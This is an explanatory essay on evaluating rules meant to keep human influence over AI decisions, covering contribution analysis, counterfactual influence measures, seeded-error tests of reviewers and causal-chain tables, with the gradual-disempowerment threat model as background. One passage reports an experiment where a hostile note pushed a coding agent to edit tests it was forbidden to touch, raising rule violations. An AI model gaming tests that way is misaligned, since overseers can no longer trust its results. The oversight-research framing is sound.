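# Theory-based evaluation and contribution analysis for testing rules meant to preserve human influence over AI

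## What is being tested, and why a trial is often out of reach

Theory-based evaluation is a way of judging whether a policy works by testing each step that should lead to its result. Evaluators developed it for social programmes such as job training, where they often had no good way to compare the people a programme reached with similar people it missed. Contribution analysis, the Canadian evaluator John Mayne's version of the approach, leads to a reasoned claim that the policy was one of the causes of a result. Both also suit newer rules meant to keep people able to influence decisions as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of the work.

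One such rule requires a person to approve an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect. For example, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a Dutch municipality whose caseworkers assess benefit claims with Avola, a program that applies the written law on eligibility as coded rules. Avola supplies an assessment and the caseworker makes the final decision. Avola is simpler than the machine-learning systems most people now mean by AI, but the division of labour is the same.

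The files would reveal little about whether this rule keeps people in charge, because a caseworker's approval looks the same on paper whether the caseworker studied the claim or clicked through it. The rate at which caseworkers reject the algorithm's recommendations is somewhat more informative. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six systems in state and county agencies, uses that rate to test whether oversight is merely nominal. But a low rate could mean either that reviewers approve everything without checking or that the recommendations are good. Even caseworkers who do catch mistakes may have caught them before the rule existed, out of professional habit. So the evaluator has to establish whether people still have human influence, meaning the degree to which outcomes would change if the relevant people judged or wanted otherwise, and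 then whether the rule contributes to it.

### The worry behind the rules

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe the loss that such rules should prevent. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, they argue, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen a society that can run without people. A government that lives on income tax needs citizens who can work, and a police force made up of people includes some who may refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, already need their citizens less, and those citizens have less hold over the government.

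Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does most of the work that people do now, institutions lose much of their reason to heed people. This can happen even if every AI system follows its instructions. Competition drives the change, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that does not. Losses of influence also spread from one area to another, as when companies use the wealth they earn from AI to shape the law. The most extreme outcome they describe is an irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe. Their case rests on incentives and historical analogy, not on measurements of a decline already under way.

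Their account does explain what an approval rule is for. A benefits office used to need caseworkers to decide claims, so it relied on their judgement as well as their labour. Once software can decide claims, only the approval rule keeps caseworkers involved. Kulveit and colleagues' remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on AI autonomy, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They list as an open research question how to measure whether any such remedy works.

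Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios under-specify the social mechanisms and treat technology as the force that moves history. He argues that their feedback loops only ever reinforce the risk, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. As counterevidence, he cites resistance to new technology, from the English machine-breakers of 1811–1812 to the Writers Guild of America's demands for rules on AI in 2023. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the danger seriously, but also says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

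Some authors have tried to fill the gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a three-step pathway from AI systems with general capabilities, to the displacement of human labour, to people's loss of autonomy. This pathway is too coarse to show where a caseworker's approval would interrupt it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a narrower mechanism, in which AI systems allocate resources according to what is conspicuous, human deliberation then comes to look like a burden, and eventually nobody can contest the result. But it is set around 2049, after the arrival of human-level AI, so an evaluator in a present-day benefits office could make little use of it.

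Jedlička's charge seems too strong in one respect, because Kulveit and colleagues do name specific pressures: AI labour is easy to copy and lightly regulated, and people stop investing in skills that machines may soon replace. His point about the missing counterforces is more convincing. Laws that keep people in decisions are among those counterforces, so evidence on whether they work bears directly on the dispute. Evaluators can gather it without first deciding who is right about the distant future, because a claimant whose caseworker no longer reads the file has lost something either way.

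The loss at issue is institutional and differs from what may happen to an individual who leans on a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that users might adopt false beliefs or hand over value-laden decisions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They describe the disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind they studied, so the low figure is not evidence that a benefits office is safe from it.

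### Three kinds of rule

A structural AI intervention is a rule or institution that changes how people and AI systems share decisions across an organisation or society, rather than changing one model. Three kinds recur in law and in proposals:

- An oversight duty requires a person to monitor, review or be able to override an AI system. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation and Article 14 of its AI Act both rely on human oversight, as the account in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes clear.
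- A disclosure rule requires an organisation to tell users, the public or a regulator about an AI system or its use. The municipality that de Troya and colleagues studied keeps a public register of its algorithms, with 18 systems in use, Avola among them.
- A delegation limit reserves certain decisions or actions for people, as a law would if it allowed only a judge to pass sentence.

### Attribution and the missing comparison

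Attribution means showing that the intervention caused a result, or a measured share of it. This is difficult because it depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. If *Y*(1) is the outcome in an office with the rule and *Y*(0) is the outcome in the same office at the same time without it, the effect of the rule is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), but evaluators can observe only one of these outcomes. They estimate the other from a comparison group of similar people or offices without the rule. The best way to form this group is by random assignment. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* defines a randomised controlled trial for British police forces as one that assigns participants by chance to an experimental or a control group, so that the only expected difference between the groups is the tool or system under test.

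The estimated effect of a rule can depend heavily on the comparison used. Suppose caseworkers in one town stop 40 of every 100 wrong recommendations before an approval rule and 60 afterwards. The rule appears to have added 20. Suppose also that a neighbouring town without the rule went from 40 to 55 in the same months, because a benefits scandal had made caseworkers everywhere warier. The estimate then falls to (60 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 5. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, gives the rule's effect only if the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

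Rules about AI often leave no comparable group outside the rule, because a national or European law usually takes effect for everyone it covers on the same date. Evaluators can compare the years before and after, but the estimate then includes the effects of other events, such as a scandal. They can also compare countries, but Jedlička stresses how far the legal and economic institutions of the European Union, China and the United States differ, and those differences would shape the use of AI with or without the rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be much less effective if they are not widely adopted, because competitors outside the rule gain an advantage. A trial in a few volunteer agencies could therefore give a misleading estimate of the rule's effect on all agencies.

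Trials may also be too short to detect a loss of human control. Decreases in control may be too subtle to notice until people have ceded authority, a danger that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* raises for armed forces. In a six-month trial of the approval rule, most caseworkers would still remember how to assess a claim by hand. The evaluator would want to know whether their successors could do so after ten years with the software, but few agencies would withhold a safeguard from a control group for that long.

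The AI system may also change during a trial. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, lists a stable intervention among the conditions for an experiment, along with a well-defined population, well-defined outcomes and a large enough sample. Developers revise AI tools as they learn from use, and systems that go on learning can improve or degrade by themselves. A trial may therefore produce sound results about a version no longer in use. Baselines are also hard to establish, especially where AI takes over a complex or subjective task that nobody had measured.

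Finally, many causes act together. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* gives the example of an allowance to attract nurses to rural areas. Its success may depend on the size of the allowance, but also on employment rates in nursing, the places on offer and the nurses' own backgrounds, so it can't be attributed to any one factor alone. Similarly, an approval rule may be introduced alongside new software, a reorganisation and a change of management, which could also affect the outcome.

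### From attribution to contribution

Under these conditions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat advises evaluators to ask instead whether the intervention made a noticeable contribution to the outcome, given the many factors at work, and in what way. A contribution claim is a reasoned statement, backed by evidence, that the intervention was one of the causes that together produced a result. In the example of the two towns, the scandal may have made caseworkers willing to refuse a recommendation, while the rule gave them the authority to do it. If neither would have been enough alone, there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them, but the claim that the rule contributed can still be true, and evidence can still count against it.

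To support such a claim, the evaluator needs a theory of change, which states the chain of steps from a rule to its intended result and the assumptions behind each step. A link assumption is a condition that must hold for one step to lead to the next. For instance, caseworkers can correct a wrong recommendation only if they have information showing that it is wrong. Theory-based evaluation tests this chain link by link instead of measuring only the final result.

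Astbury and Leeuw (2010), in *Unpacking Black Boxes*, trace theory-based evaluation to Edward Suchman, whose *Evaluative Research* (1967) was perhaps the first call to open the "black box" of a social programme and test what happens inside. Carol Weiss took up the idea in 1972 and returned to it for decades. Huey-Tsyh Chen wrote a book on it, *Theory-Driven Evaluations* (1990), with a chapter on the causal processes that link a programme to its outcome. Mayne introduced contribution analysis in 1999, in a setting where evaluators had performance measures but seldom an experiment. These writers were all dissatisfied with studies that reported whether a programme had worked but could not explain why. Astbury and Leeuw note that a programme with a faulty theory will fail however well its staff carry it out. The result alone does not show whether a programme failed for that reason or because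 it was poorly delivered.

The best-known illustration is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. Weiss's 1995 essay *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* breaks the scheme into about fifteen small steps. Young people must hear about the training, sign up and attend regularly; trainers must teach marketable skills; jobs with adequate pay must exist nearby; employers must hire the trainees, who must then stay. The scheme's sponsors assume that young people lack work because they lack skills and good working habits. If the real obstacle is a shortage of entry-level jobs, the scheme fails near the end, after the teaching has gone well, and following the steps shows where. Weiss also thought that following the steps made outside events a less plausible explanation of the result, but she added that grandiose promises were premature because only a few large evaluations of this kind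 had been completed.

### The case for a trial

Experimentalists reply that evidence that each step in a theory occurred does not show that the steps made the difference, and research on job training, Weiss's own subject, supports them. She reports that the best programmes raise employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent compared with people who do not take part. A scheme in San Diego was praised as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group had jobs. Five years on, some of that difference had faded. Without a control group, an evaluator would have found trainees who attended, learned and went on to find work, and every link in the chain would have looked sound, even though most of those trainees would have found work anyway. The people who wrote the theory are the most likely to be satisfied with such evidence.

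A trial can also contradict a plausible expectation about AI, with results that reasoning alone could not have established. Several US states had held back from using algorithms in child protection because they feared built-in bias. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with 4,681 participants, in which teams deciding which reported families to investigate could consult an algorithm's risk score for a random set of them. Children in that set later had fewer hospital stays for conditions associated with maltreatment, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. Disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status halved.

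The experiment randomly assigned access to the algorithm, and human workers made the decisions in both groups. The trial therefore shows that people with the tool did better than people without it. It does not show whether a rule requiring a human decision does any good. Testing that would require a comparison with the algorithm acting alone, or with a weaker form of review.

Parts of an oversight duty can still be tested by experiment, and the UK government's advice on AI is to explore experimental methods first and rule out those that are not feasible. Experiments are easier with digital tools than with roads or hospitals, because an agency can control who gets access and when. It can randomise access, its start date, or encouragement and training to use a tool that everyone has. An agency introducing an approval rule office by office could randomise the order and compare early offices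 with late ones. Where it cannot randomise, a cut-off may help. For example, if only claims above a certain sum require approval, claims just above and just below that sum should be similar, so the agency could compare them.

Such designs work best for immediate effects where somebody still controls the roll-out. The same guidance recommends theory-based methods where AI enters a complex system or arrives with other changes, where the likely outcomes are uncertain, and where it matters how and for whom the intervention works. It also acknowledges that these methods do not aim to put a precise figure on the impact. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's general manual on evaluation, counts both theory-based and experimental approaches as ways of assessing impact, and one study may use the two together. For the approval rule, a trial could establish whether caseworkers with twenty minutes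 per claim stop more wrong recommendations than caseworkers with five. Finding out whether they still have the twenty minutes three years after the law took effect would require staffing records and interviews.

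## Defining human influence so that it can be measured

An oversight duty puts a person somewhere in a decision so that they can influence it, but their presence, though easy to check, doesn't show that they can. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programs that write software, describes approval steps that only record a click before an action the person has no way to change. It advises testers to follow a proposed action from approval to its lasting effects and to check that a rejection blocks every path to those effects. The guide writer's own approval queue failed this audit.

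A working reject button may not be enough to give a person influence. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that a person in the loop may be able to affect only the less morally important parts of a process, may lack information, or may be unable to respond well in the circumstances. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. An office can therefore comply fully with an approval rule while its caseworkers have no influence.

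### Influence as a counterfactual

For a single yes-or-no decision, the definition of human influence becomes a difference between two probabilities:

P(*D*=1 | do(*H*=1)) − P(*D*=1 | do(*H*=0))

*D* is the final decision, *H* is the person's judgement and P stands for probability. In a benefits office, *D*=1 could mean that the office refuses a claim, and *H*=1 that the caseworker thinks it should. In causal inference, "do" means setting something to a value while leaving the rest of the situation alone. The formula is the chance that the office refuses the claim if the caseworker judges that it should, minus the chance that it refuses the same claim if she judges that it should not. A result of 1 means that the decision always follows her judgement, and 0 means that her judgement makes no difference.

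The "do" is there because caseworkers and software read the same files and often agree. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims by itself and refuses 200. Caseworkers then read the files, but nobody acts on their opinions, so their influence is zero. They would have refused 180 of the 200 claims that the software refused and 20 of the 800 that it granted. An analyst with only the records would see that the office refused 90% of the claims that caseworkers wanted to refuse and 2.5% of the others, and could mistake this gap of 87.5 percentage points for strong influence.

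The result also depends on which judgement counts as *H*. If *H* is the verdict the caseworker enters on the screen, influence will be close to 1 wherever the reject button works, even if she always enters what the software recommends. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a system can redistribute attention, confidence and responsibility while a human operator remains responsible for the final decision. For an approval rule, *H* should therefore be the judgement the caseworker would reach from the file without seeing the recommendation. However, if the software draws her attention to a payslip she had missed and she rightly changes her mind, the formula counts that as lost influence. An evaluator therefore needs to look at why people changed their minds as well as how often.

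The AI's influence has a matching definition. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) treats an AI system as the cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. For example, AI image reading causes a clinician to miss a cancer if she would have found it unaided. Human and AI influence need not add up to 1. If an office refuses a claim only when the caseworker and the software both recommend refusal, a different recommendation from either would have prevented any refusal that occurs.

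### Tracking, tracing and the deciding vote

Philosophers have worked on a related idea, "meaningful human control", since the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for it. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. The second, tracing, requires a link from the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

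Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give a counterfactual account of tracking, in which a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The influence formula has the same structure. A system can produce good results without tracking the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Similarly, a long run of decisions that caseworkers agree with does not establish that the decisions depend on the caseworkers.

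Tracking is broader than influence over a decision, because the reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator rather than the person using the system. It is also harder to measure, because people must first settle which moral reasons are relevant, and they may disagree. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that no one had yet specified general system properties for putting the two conditions into practice.

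Tracing bases responsibility for an outcome on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, an evaluator who finds an official answerable for an AI system's decisions has not shown that the official could change any of them.

Voting theory offers a closer match. The Penrose–Banzhaf index measures a voter's power as the chance that changing her vote alone would change the result. Suppose a panel of three decides by majority whether to refuse a claim, and two of its members vote independently, each equally likely to vote either way. The panel then refuses with probability 3/4 if the third member votes to refuse and 1/4 if she votes to grant. The difference, 1/2, is both her influence by the formula and her Penrose–Banzhaf index.

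*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) states that this index assumes votes are uncorrelated and each option is equally likely. *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* (2021) compares it with the Shapley–Shubik index, which assumes that voters' preferences are positively correlated and gives the same panel member a power of 1/3. AI can produce a more extreme correlation. If the other two members always accept the same software's recommendation, they always vote alike, so the third member has no influence on the outcome even though her voting rights are unchanged.

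The evaluator must also decide whose judgement to vary in the comparison. Under the Penrose–Banzhaf assumptions, each voter in an electorate of a million has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding a majority vote, although the voters together determine the result completely. For a rule meant to protect the public's influence, the evaluator has to ask what would happen if many people, not just one, wanted something else.

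### Override rates, review times and seeded errors

Evaluators cannot directly set what a caseworker thinks (*H*), so every practical measure is a proxy for the formula. The easiest to collect is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output. Rates above zero are harder to interpret. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight, and recommends reading such figures alongside reviews of individual cases.

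Suppose two offices each override 3% of AI recommendations. The evaluator runs a seeded-error test, inserting 100 AI outputs known to be wrong into each office's normal workflow to see how many reviewers catch. The first office catches 70. The second catches 3, as one would expect if its caseworkers rejected 3% of recommendations at random.

If the software is wrong on 40 claims in every 1,000, and reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, the first office stops about 28 wrong decisions and the second about one. Nearly all of the second office's 30 overrides reverse recommendations that were right. The catch rates are somewhat uncertain because they rest on only 100 seeded errors, but their plausible ranges (roughly 60 to 78% for the first office and 1 to 9% for the second) are far apart.

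*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of test, and suggests replaying near misses as well as inserting invented failures. The evaluator must make sure that a missed seeded error never reaches a real claimant. The errors must also resemble the ones the software makes, or the catch rate will mislead. Reviewers might spot an absurd income figure every time and still overlook a plausible misreading of the rules on shared custody. Evaluators can check for this by recording real defects that come to light later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log whether a person reviewed each AI output and whether defects emerged during review, after it, or only once the output was in use. Such a log can reveal types of error that nobody thought to seed, though it will still omit errors that are never found.

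A seeded-error test also works only where there is a known right answer, so it is of little use for a discretionary payment on which two conscientious caseworkers could differ. A low catch rate is also ambiguous, because caseworkers may be deferring to the software or may be unable to recognise the error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests measuring their unaided catch rate too. If they catch 75 of 100 errors when they work alone and 3 when they see the recommendation, they have the skill but are not using it.

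Review time can rule out serious review but cannot establish it. If a competent caseworker needs twenty minutes per claim, caseworkers who each approve 120 claims in an eight-hour day cannot be reviewing them seriously, because they have at most four minutes for each. But a file may stay open for twenty minutes while the caseworker answers the telephone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats time as a question of capacity and recommends that the system slow down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain.

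### Judgements recorded before the advice

A more direct measure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Suppose an office does this for 1,000 cases. In 120 of them the reviewer's initial judgement differs from the AI's recommendation, and in 30 of those the final decision matches the reviewer's initial judgement. The reviewers' influence in disagreements is 30/120, or 25%.

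This figure comes from applying the formula to those 120 cases, assuming that the office always follows the shared view when reviewer and AI agree. When the AI recommends refusal, the office refuses with probability 1 if the reviewer also favours refusal, and with probability 0.75 if she favours granting the claim, because the AI prevails in three disagreements out of four. The difference is 0.25.

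If reviewers never override a recommendation they initially agreed with, the override rate is 30/1,000, or 3%, which is the disagreement rate (12%) times influence in disagreements (25%). Reviewers who disagreed in 3% of cases and always prevailed would have the same override rate, as would reviewers who disagreed in 60% of cases and prevailed in 5% of those disagreements. An evaluator who knew only the override rate could not tell these three groups apart.

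The 880 cases of agreement are less informative. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we cannot infer reliance on AI when a person's initial decision matches its advice. If the reviewers had disagreed with the AI in those 880 cases, they might have had the same 25% influence. But these may be the clearest cases, where a dissenting reviewer would have met more resistance or shown more confidence.

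When nobody recorded a prior judgement, a control group can provide an estimate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who decided cases without AI advice with others who decided the same cases with it. If 40% disagree with the AI on a case without seeing its advice, but only 10% do after seeing it, the advice appears to have changed the judgement of 30 of every 40 potential dissenters, which leaves influence at 25%. This works only if the two groups would have judged alike without the advice.

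Recording a prior judgement can change behaviour, since a reviewer who has written down an opinion may be less willing to drop it. To learn how the office normally works, an evaluator could ask for prior judgements on a random sample of cases and compare the final decisions in that sample with those in the remaining cases.

### Randomising when someone intervenes

Experimenters can also randomise the intervention itself. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, did this for AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. In one set of tests, an agent handled customers' orders in a simulated shop. Each time the agent proposed using a tool, such as one that cancels an order, a random draw with even odds determined whether the action went ahead directly or went to a reviewer first. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the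 customer for more information.

Because the draw was repeated at each step, a single run gave evidence about many decision points. The researchers estimated how much a review at a given step would change the expected final result, given everything that had happened so far. This estimate includes any effect the review has on what the agent does later.

In the shop, reviews made an agent built on the model GPT-5 nano more likely to complete its task when it was cancelling orders or changing items, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing actions that only looked up information had almost no effect on average, but reviewing look-ups of account details helped. Effects also varied within a group of actions in a separate test on a simulated phone. Reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation steps raised its score by an uncertain 1.8 points (95% confidence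 interval −0.2 to 3.8), while reviewing one tool in that group, which turns a date into a timestamp, raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

In a third experiment, the random intervention was harmful by design, and its effect depended on timing. After a failed attempt at a coding problem, an agent received either a neutral note or one that urged it to edit tests it was not allowed to touch. The hostile note raised rule violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt remained.

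These results do not measure human influence, because the reviewer was another AI model, GPT-6 Luna, and the main outcome was task success. Sawarni and colleagues also used relatively small models and did not adjust their intervals for the many comparisons, so they treat the estimates as leads for further trials. The same design would measure human influence if a person did the reviewing and the outcome were whether the final result matched that person's judgement.

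Even then, switching review on and off would show the effect of having a review, not the effect of the reviewer's judgement. Assigning claims at random to stricter and more lenient caseworkers comes closer to setting *H*. For example, one group of caseworkers might refuse 30% of claims unaided and another group 10%. If both groups have the same refusal rate once the software is in use, their judgements are not affecting the decisions.

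### Judgements that AI has already shaped

All these measures start from the person's judgement, which prolonged use of AI may have changed. Sharma and colleagues studied this problem in private use of Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Under this definition, deference alone does not make her disempowered.

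They analysed conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one step of a human rater's. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort the user's grasp of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

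The ratings mostly concern potential, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person values or does afterwards. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. They also saw only single conversations, so they could not follow a person over months.

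In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when the transcript contained signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values. An evaluator should therefore not treat caseworkers' satisfaction with an AI system as evidence that they still exercise their own judgement. Comparing the unaided judgements of long-term users with those of colleagues new to the software would be more informative, if the two groups are otherwise similar.

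### The levels problem

People may decide every case but no longer choose the objectives, options or data. Suppose software screens 1,000 claims, settles 950 and sends 50 to caseworkers, who have complete influence over those 50. A study of only the 50 would measure their influence as 100%, but their direct influence across all the claims is at most 5%, and someone else chose the criteria for selecting the 50. If the software also selects which documents appear in the file, even a judgement that a caseworker records before seeing its advice depends partly on the software.

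Baum and colleagues describe the same gap in terms of proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons are close to an action, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader plans and values, such as the wish to arrive home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to reasons to brake or give way and still fail to serve the plan for the whole trip.

For AI agents they doubt that case-by-case review can work at all. Their example is a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose the benefit of delegating, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss things she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for referral in advance, then inspect what happened and revise them. They have not tested this philosophical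 proposal, and they discuss the risk that it too creates an illusion of control.

The formula can be applied at each level if the evaluator changes what *H* and *D* stand for. At the level of objectives, *H* might be a town council's view on whether to favour families at risk of eviction, and *D* the pattern of awards over the following year. If the council changes its policy and the pattern stays the same, the council has little influence, even if caseworkers review each claim carefully. Gaube and colleagues separate oversight into a real-time layer for single outputs, a systemic layer where people redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance layer for enforcing legal and contractual duties. Each layer could have its own *H* and *D*.

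Increasing influence at one level can also reduce it at another. A caseworker who overrides software that faithfully applies the council's rules increases her own influence and reduces the council's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always track its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as legislators. Before measuring anything, an evaluator therefore has to state whose influence the rule is meant to preserve, and over what.

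### Accuracy and fairness

More human influence does not necessarily mean better decisions. In the 120 disagreements above, suppose the AI was wrong in 40 and right in 80. If reviewers in one office prevailed in 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 80, they corrected 20 errors and introduced 10. If reviewers in a second office prevailed in 5 of the 40 and 25 of the 80, they corrected 5 errors and introduced 25. Influence in disagreements is 25% in both offices, but reviewers reduce errors in the first and increase them in the second. For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends assessing people's responses to correct and incorrect AI outputs separately.

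Research on criminal justice suggests that more human influence may lead to worse decisions in some settings. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which people with algorithmic advice made more accurate predictions than people without it, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. It also cites a study of sentencing in which a convict's race predicted when the sentence departed from the algorithm's advice, and Black convicts tended to receive longer sentences. In such a court, a rule that gave judges more influence could make sentences less fair.

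Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who stops nothing does no damage when the software is always right. An evaluator of rules meant to preserve human influence must also consider influence itself, because without it people could not correct the software if it began to fail or if they came to want something different from it. The evaluator should measure influence, accuracy and fairness separately, so that those who decide on the rule can see when improving one worsens another.

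## Writing down the causal chain and finding the link that failed

A seeded-error test can show that caseworkers let most wrong recommendations through, but not why. They may never have opened the files, or they may have read them carefully and missed the mistakes, and an agency would need a different remedy for each problem. To find out which, the evaluator writes down every step that has to happen between the rule and its intended result, then looks for the steps that cases fail to complete.

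### Working back from the result

Learning for Sustainability's online guide *Using a theory of change (ToC) to better understand your program* advises planners to start from the ultimate goal and work backwards to what must happen first. Planners then examine the assumptions at each step and choose indicators before deciding on activities. An evaluator of an existing rule can't choose the activity, because the legislature already has, but working backwards still helps because the evaluator has to ask what came just before the result. An evaluator who starts from the rule tends to jump to the result its backers promised, such as concluding that errors fall because caseworkers review refusals.

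Suppose a benefits agency's AI system recommends 10,000 refusals a year, and 800 of them are wrong, meaning that a careful caseworker with the complete file and no advice from the system would have granted the claim. A new rule requires a caseworker to review each recommended refusal before it takes effect. The rule is supposed to get those 800 people their benefit.

For a claimant to receive a corrected decision, the file must first reach the caseworker. She must then examine it, notice the mistake, and override the recommendation, and the agency must let her decision stand. Each step names a person or part of the agency that must do a particular thing. "Oversight improves" would not be a usable step, because nobody could check whether it had happened.

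Vague steps in a causal chain are easy to miss. In *Theory of Change Analysis* (*Canadian Journal of Program Evaluation*, 2017), Mayne re-examined a theory he had written earlier for a child-nutrition programme. One step was that the programme "reached" mothers with young children. He realised this could mean that the mothers had heard about the training, received an invitation, or attended at least one session. He had expected few new insights from the exercise and admits he was wrong.

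Next, the evaluator writes down the link assumption behind each step and the risk to it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes risks as outside influences or events that may stop a link from working. Mayne treats a risk as the failure of an assumption, so he lists only assumptions. A separate column for risks is still useful when someone can name what is most likely to go wrong. The last column in the table below describes what the evaluator would see if the link had failed.

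| Step | Assumption | Main risk | Evidence of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's case system sends the refusal to a caseworker | The system recognises every refusal | Some refusals go out as automatic letters | Refusal letters with no reviewer in the log |
| The caseworker examines the file | She has time to do it | Managers count only closed cases | Approvals within seconds, documents never opened |
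| She notices the mistake | The file shows the facts, and she can recognise what they mean | The screen displays only documents that the software selected | Missed seeded errors in files she did examine |
| She overrides the recommendation | She can do so without penalty | An override needs a written justification and an approval does not | Notes or interviews that reveal doubts about claims she approved |
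| The agency lets the override stand | Supervisors and software respect her decision | An overnight update restores the recommendation | Overridden claims that still end in refusal |

The evaluator should fill in the last column before collecting data. Weiss warned that loosely worded theories may be impossible to test because the data will fit several interpretations, and that a theory should spell out what it does not assume as well as what it does. For the third step, the evaluator might specify that the link has failed if caseworkers miss more than a fifth of the seeded errors in files they have examined.

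A causal chain can also have too many steps. Mayne's rule of thumb is that a diagram with more than 13 results may be a mess rather than a theory of change, and he recommends splitting a complicated theory into several smaller ones. The step in which a caseworker notices an error could have its own theory. Mayne uses a model in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. A caseworker who does not know the rules on shared custody lacks the capability to notice an error in applying them. If her screen does not show the payslip that contradicts the software, she lacks the opportunity. If she assumes that the software is right, she has little motivation to look.

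Some links do not need a new test. Weiss points out that evaluators of programmes to help people stop smoking measure how many participants quit but not whether their health improves, because earlier research has established that quitting improves health. Similarly, an evaluator of the review rule need not prove that people in need are better off with a benefit than without it.

### Multiplying the links

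Suppose the evaluator can measure how many of the 800 wrong refusals get past each step. Each rate below applies only to cases that got past the previous step.

| Link | Rate | Wrong refusals still on course for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a caseworker | 90% | 720 |
| Caseworker really examines it | 60% | 432 |
| She notices the error | 50% | 216 |
| She overrides the recommendation | 80% | 173 |
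| The override stands | 90% | 156 |

The share of errors that the agency corrects is the product of the rates:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.194

So review corrects about 156 wrong refusals and leaves 644 in place. Fewer than one in five wrongly refused claimants gets the benefit, even though no single rate is below 50%.

If the agency carried out the rule perfectly, every refusal would reach a caseworker and she would examine every one. The first two rates would be 100%, and the product would rise to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, or 288 corrections. Poor execution therefore accounts for 132 of the 644 uncorrected errors. The theory behind the rule accounts for the other 512, which would remain even with full compliance because caseworkers would not notice the error, would not act on it, or would not prevail.

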